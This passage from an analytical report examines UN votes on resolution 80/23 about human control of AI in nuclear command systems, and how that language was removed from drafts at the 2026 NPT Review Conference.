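| India | Abstained | Needs more deliberation; AI could improve command systems | Timing and drafting |
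| Pakistan | Abstained | Omits other nuclear risks from AI and differences between states | Scope and drafting |
| Israel | Against | No explanation listed | Unknown |
| North Korea | Against | No explanation listed | Unknown |

### Why governments that accept the principle withheld their votes

The three Western powers' joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), addresses the resolution in three sentences. The governments say they could not support a text that "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications, then repeat the 2022 pledge almost word for word. They therefore saw no contradiction between holding to the principle and rejecting the Assembly's version of it.

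Their complaint about balance is partly fair, but it does not explain why they voted against the resolution. Australia made much the same complaint and voted in favour, because it thought the text sent "an important demand signal" on human control. Switzerland also voted in favour, although it wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses. At the committee's next meeting, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate said that this paragraph mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI. Japan, a close American ally, thought the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. The resolution also does not prohibit AI in command systems. A government could use AI to sort radar data and still meet the demand in paragraph 1.

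The three powers may have had stronger objections that they did not state. The demand covers more than their pledge, and paragraph 2 asks them to publish how they keep control, which they have never done in any detail. Mennesson and Harjani think that the recognised nuclear powers that voted against the resolution wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argue that the major nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid future commitments that could limit their strategy. These are inferences from the voting pattern, but I would expect a government worried about precedent to behave roughly this way.

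The resolution's link to disarmament could be another unstated reason. It opens by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, and each of its first three operative paragraphs applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". But the Western powers did not raise this link against the AI text. In the same statement, they objected to other nuclear drafts, saying these misrepresented the balance of NPT obligations or referred to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Resolution 80/23 does not mention that treaty.

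Russia's objections were mostly about procedure. Its delegate called it "counterproductive" to separate nuclear AI from the wider subject of strategic stability, and said that such talks should be held primarily among nuclear-armed states. The five-power process would be the obvious place for them, but there is no public record that the five have discussed AI there. Russia also argued that the text was premature without a shared definition of AI or human control, since any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations".

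The point about definitions has more merit. Switzerland supported the resolution but said that it neglected what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of control and oversight among the questions that states still have to answer. But paragraph 3 asks states to develop common understandings of these terms, so the lack of definitions is a better argument for amending the text than for opposing it.

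India accepted the principle most explicitly. Its delegate said humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but thought the subject needed more discussion and states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Patil and Rawat expect little automation of India's nuclear command in the short to medium term. They also argue that India cannot risk "doctrinal rigidity" while its rivals adopt AI, which would be a reason to avoid publishing a detailed policy.

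Pakistan had endorsed the 2022 wording through the Blueprint for Action, but it also abstained. According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states manage those systems and disclose information about them. The second objection is substantive because much of what the resolution adds is a common expectation of publication.

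China may share that concern. When it explained its vote on a separate Japanese draft, it argued, as usual, for voluntary transparency and against a uniform standard, but it did not apply that argument to the AI resolution in those remarks. By abstaining, China neither endorsed the publication of doctrines nor opposed a text that cites its own affirmation of human control.

Committee rules prevent sponsors from explaining their votes, so Mexico had to make its case beforehand. It presented the text as the product of open consultations and warned that failing to act could lead to "a catastrophic scenario". Egypt, which voted in favour, said afterwards that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament and risk reduction to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it. Zimbabwe, another supporter, stressed that a demand for human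 control was not a licence to use nuclear weapons. Any such text must contend with many supporters who will accept rules for nuclear command only as a temporary measure on the way to disarmament, and with nuclear-armed states that want to keep decisions about their command systems to themselves.

### The broader resolutions on military AI

Two other resolutions help distinguish objections to the UN as a forum from objections to a nuclear text. The Assembly adopted one of them, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (79/239), on 24 December 2024. It concerns military AI in general and refers to "human judgment and control over the use of force". It does not mention nuclear weapons, but its definition of the subject does not exclude them. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations'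 *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

The follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed on the same day as the nuclear text, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The committee vote had been 163 to 5, also with 5 abstentions. The resolution arranges informal exchanges among states in Geneva, which Klare describes as a three-day gathering in 2026. It covers military AI as a whole, whereas 80/23 focuses on nuclear command systems.

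The United States supported the 2024 resolution but voted against the follow-up in 2025, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called attempts to settle the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty", but welcomed talks elsewhere. The explanation concerned the broader resolution, but its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to one that makes demands about nuclear command.

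Britain and France neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained on it, so they seem to have had a problem with the nuclear text in particular rather than with discussing military AI at the UN. China, India and Pakistan also do not appear among its opponents or abstainers. The nuclear text received 49 fewer votes in favour than the broader resolution and 39 more abstentions.

### Legal force and the TPNW declaration

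Resolution 80/23 does not legally require any state to keep humans in control. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can generally only recommend action to governments, so neither "demands" in paragraph 1 nor "urges" in paragraph 2 creates a legal duty. The Assembly can make decisions about its own work, so paragraph 4 could place the subject on the 2026 agenda. That allowed states to propose a follow-up but did not require them to.

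A resolution can have an indirect legal effect, because customary international law develops from what states do and accept as law, and Assembly votes can be evidence of what they accept. But in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions against nuclear use did not establish a legal ban, noting that several had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. Resolution 80/23 would similarly be weak evidence of a customary rule, because none of the states that operate nuclear command systems voted for it. Its practical use is political, since other governments can cite it when they ask a nuclear power what it means by human control and why it has not published a policy.

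A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the TPNW made a similar appeal at the end of the treaty's first review conference. They called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of bringing AI and other new technologies into nuclear command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report in 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Another 26 states attended as signatories and 46 as observers.

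The TPNW has bound its parties since 2021, but they have already renounced nuclear weapons, and a conference declaration cannot impose duties on states outside the treaty. The United States, Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan reject any argument that the TPNW contributes to customary law, and India says that the treaty does not bind it. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, nevertheless argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers. She cited a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and France's wider compensation law for test victims, but neither concerns human control of nuclear weapons.

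## The human control paragraph at the 2026 Review Conference

NPT parties need consensus to adopt a text at a Review Conference, whereas a majority in the General Assembly can adopt one that every nuclear power opposes. At the conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, the president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included a paragraph on human control in the first three drafts of the outcome document and left it out of the last two.

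The preparatory meetings had produced no agreed text for Viet to build on. Harold Agyeman, Ghana's UN ambassador and chair of the 2025 session, circulated recommendations in advance, but the parties did not agree on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. Viet wrote his own draft and issued it unusually early, on 6 May. Delegates in 2022 had waited until the final week for a comparable text, according to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026).

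### From the zero draft to Rev.2

Two unofficial, user-made comparisons reproduce the paragraph in full. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* covers the first two drafts, and a second comparison with the same title covers the next revision. Their wording matches the passages that the UN press office and observers quoted, but those passages omit some phrases.

In paragraph 61 of Viet's first text, which he called the zero draft, the parties would have called for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times". This wording concerns control of the weapons themselves, so it could cover storage and alert levels as well as launch. Whether it covers warning is less clear, because an AI system that misreads a satellite image does not control any weapon. The paragraph did not mention AI, but it asked the parties to work towards measures on emerging technologies and gave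 two examples of the risks: interference with communications and command and control, and the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces. Entanglement arises when both forces rely on the same satellites or radars, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many delegations supported the human control wording. Several said the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems, and several wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons.

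The first revision, Rev.1, partly met both requests on 13 May. Its paragraph 60 named AI as a particular concern, a change that the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes to pressure from several states. The parties would have called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", and the draft kept the phrase "at all times".

Rev.1 used the 2022 pledge's phrase "human control and involvement" but left out the steps that inform a decision and carry it out. It mentioned only the decision, as Biden and Xi had done in 2024. In the earlier example of a missile warning, an AI system could have sent its classification straight to the president without clearly breaching the paragraph. The change also weakened the paragraph's coverage of what happens after an order, since software that relays the order and fires the missile does not make the decision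 to use it. States that had asked for firmer language on decisions got it, but the paragraph was narrower than in the zero draft.

Rev.1 also welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' statements "to this effect" without identifying them. The 2022 pledge, the Biden-Xi statement and Russia's national report of March 2026 could all qualify. The wording was generous to the five powers because "welcomes" expresses approval, whereas the Assembly had only taken note of the Western and US-Chinese commitments. It also obscured the difference between a promise that covers the warning chain and one that covers only the final choice.

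On 17 May Viet circulated Rev.2, in which paragraph 59 called for the "full and effective" maintenance of human control. "Full" made the call more emphatic, but the draft still did not specify what a person must be able to check or stop. Viet also cut both examples of risk, which contained the paragraph's only reference to command and control. A government could therefore have accepted Rev.2 without accepting that AI in its warning or communications systems was a specific problem.

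Two other changes in Rev.2 affected the follow-up. Under Rev.1, the parties would have held "transparent and evidence-based discussions" to build confidence and worked separately towards measures to reduce risk. Rev.2 combined these tasks, so the discussions would have aimed at agreed measures. Rev.2 also added a call for the parties to maximise the benefits of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. This partly addressed the Western complaint that resolution 80/23 contained too little about the benefits of AI, but it covered uses such as verification, not the military benefits of faster warning.

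| Draft | Human control | AI named | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May, paragraph 61 | Over nuclear weapons, at all times | No | Confidence-building discussions and work on risk measures |
| Rev.1, 13 May, paragraph 60 | Over decisions on use, at all times | Yes | The same, with AI as a particular concern |
| Rev.2, 17 May, paragraph 59 | Over decisions on use, "full and effective" | Yes | Discussions aimed at agreed measures, including on benefits |
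| Rev.3, 21 May | None | No | General discussions on emerging technologies |
| Rev.4, 22 May | None | No | General discussions on emerging technologies |

### How the paragraph disappeared

Viet planned to negotiate Rev.2 in open session, working through the text in order from the preamble. On 18 May delegates spent two sessions on the preamble without finishing it, so they did not reach paragraph 59. That afternoon they were still debating whether states should resolve compliance concerns by "diplomatic" or "peaceful" means, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026).

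China's delegate had suggested that morning that all sides "make deletions from the new text" and set their disputes aside, but did not single out human control, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). On 19 May Viet moved the talks into closed session and excluded non-governmental observers, so the public record stops just before the deletion.

Viet circulated Rev.3 on 21 May without the paragraph. In *One Day To Go*, a commentary published the same day, Elbahtimy (2026) found that the new draft had removed all explicit language on human control. The remaining text listed "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" as one of several suggested ways to reduce risk. A state could join such discussions without making any commitment about who decides on nuclear use.

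The replacement was part of a much larger cut, from 93 operative paragraphs in Rev.2 to 45 in Rev.3. Rev.3 asked the five nuclear-weapon states only to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce strategic risks. Some of the loss may reflect an effort to shorten the document, but a call for human control could have fitted into a single line, so length alone is a poor explanation. Viet also moved the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" from the preamble to the first operative paragraph. All five powers had already jointly endorsed that statement, but not the call for human control.

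It is not entirely clear when the human control language was removed. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists its removal among the changes in the final draft, which he calls CRP.4, in *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls the same text Rev.4 and confirms that the language was missing. But it compares Rev.4 with the zero draft, so it does not show which revision removed the language.

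Elbahtimy's commentary, written a day before the final draft existed, describes Rev.3 and quotes the phrase that replaced the language on human control. According to the UN account, the same phrase appears in Rev.4. Viet therefore dropped the language on 21 May and did not restore it on 22 May. Rauf's list may combine deletions from several drafts.

### Support for the paragraph and Russia's objection

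The proposal had support well beyond the usual advocates of disarmament. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. The Non-Aligned Movement is a large bloc of mostly developing countries, while South Korea relies on US nuclear protection. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

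Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, according to Sethi and Samudra. The published accounts give no fuller explanation. Russia had called human involvement "an absolute constant" in its national report, so it may have seen no need for the conference to ask for it, but that does not explain why it would oppose a paragraph that welcomed such statements. Russia's earlier position suggests that it may have objected more to the proposed follow-up. Rev.1 and Rev.2 called for discussions among all NPT parties, whereas Russia had told the First Committee that nuclear-armed states should take the lead.

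The public accounts do not report what China, the United States, Britain or France said about the paragraph. All four had already affirmed human control over the decision in some form, so Rev.2 would have required little new from them on that point.

At the end of the conference, the US delegate said that Washington had been "prepared to join the consensus document" in Rev.4. The United States was evidently willing to accept a document without the human control paragraph, but this does not mean that it wanted the paragraph removed. According to the UN's account, Britain's closing remarks concerned Iran's failure to cooperate with the IAEA.

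### Russia alone or the nuclear powers together

Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the earlier drafts' language on AI in nuclear command systems, and that it insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". The general phrase in Rev.3 would fit that description, but Rauf does not say that Russia proposed it. Sethi and Samudra interpret the deletion more broadly, as a sign that the nuclear-armed states intend to keep human responsibility for nuclear use open as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations".

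Sethi and Samudra's own account supports Rauf on who objected, because Russia is the only opponent they name. The Arms Control Association's reports on the open debates also support him, though weakly. They describe American, French and Chinese objections to other paragraphs, and American and Russian opposition to the neighbouring paragraph on no first use. But they mention no objection to the human control paragraph, not even Russia's, so they could have missed others.

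Sethi and Samudra rely on the nuclear powers' earlier resistance to resolution 80/23, but the comparison has limits. The resolution made a "demand" about whole command systems and urged states to publish policies, while Rev.2 made a call about decisions on use and did not mention publication. A government could reasonably have rejected the resolution and accepted the Rev.2 paragraph. China had also abstained on the resolution rather than voting against it.

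Flatoff and Kimball's report offers better evidence of a collective refusal. They write that the five nuclear powers "worked together to methodically eliminate" more specific commitments from the draft. But those commitments were to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons, and the report does not mention the human control paragraph. The UN's list of deletions from the disarmament section also includes no first use, a successor to New START and a moratorium on producing fissile material. These would have constrained doctrine or forces in ways that the human control paragraph would not.

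In other disputes, an objection from one nuclear power was sometimes enough to remove a paragraph. In the final round Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea's nuclear programme and the Zaporizhzhia power plant, apparently because Russia objected, although this upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. The United States also tried to remove support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the treaty's many supporters defeated the attempt, and Washington was still prepared to join Rev.4. The supporters of human control either pressed less hard or faced an opponent less willing to give way.

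Rauf's account of who opposed the language is therefore better supported, at least for the period before the talks closed. The other four powers may have agreed with Russia in private, traded the paragraph for something they valued more, or declined to defend it. Any of these would make them partly responsible for its loss without establishing the shared bargaining strategy that Sethi and Samudra describe.

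### The failure over Iran

The conference failed mainly because of a different sentence, in paragraph 15 of the final draft, which said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Viet put the paragraph in brackets to show that the parties had not agreed on it. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

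On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not submit the document for adoption. He told reporters that no state had blocked it, because he had never asked the parties for a decision. He called the Iran language "a very important reason" for the impasse but acknowledged difficulties with other sections. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) likewise reports that many delegations raised other concerns in their closing remarks.

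Keeping the human control paragraph in the draft would not have created a rule, because the conference did not adopt the draft. The paragraph would have had no more force than the proposals on emerging technologies and decision time in the 2022 draft, which also failed. Even if the conference had adopted it, each government would still have decided for itself what control meant.

Viet was trying to write a document that every party could accept, and he evidently judged that the paragraph on human control would make agreement harder or was something he could give up. The Rev.2 version was fairly mild. It did not prohibit AI in command systems, require inspections or call for any state to publish its procedures. Its deletion shows how little the conference could agree to say about human control, but is weak evidence of what any of the five powers plans to automate.

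The parties also lost a way to ask the five powers what their promises mean. Under Rev.3, each nuclear-weapon state would have had a session on its national report at future Review Conferences, and the UN would have circulated other states' questions in advance. Other governments could have asked Russia which actions require "decisive human involvement", or the United States what a person "in the loop" must do when a warning arrives. According to Rauf, the final draft moved these discussions from open plenaries to private meetings. On the last day the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately, and Japan agreed. Russia rejected the proposal, and China said the parties could not pick out one part of the package. The next preparatory meeting is in 2028, and the next Review Conference is in 2031.
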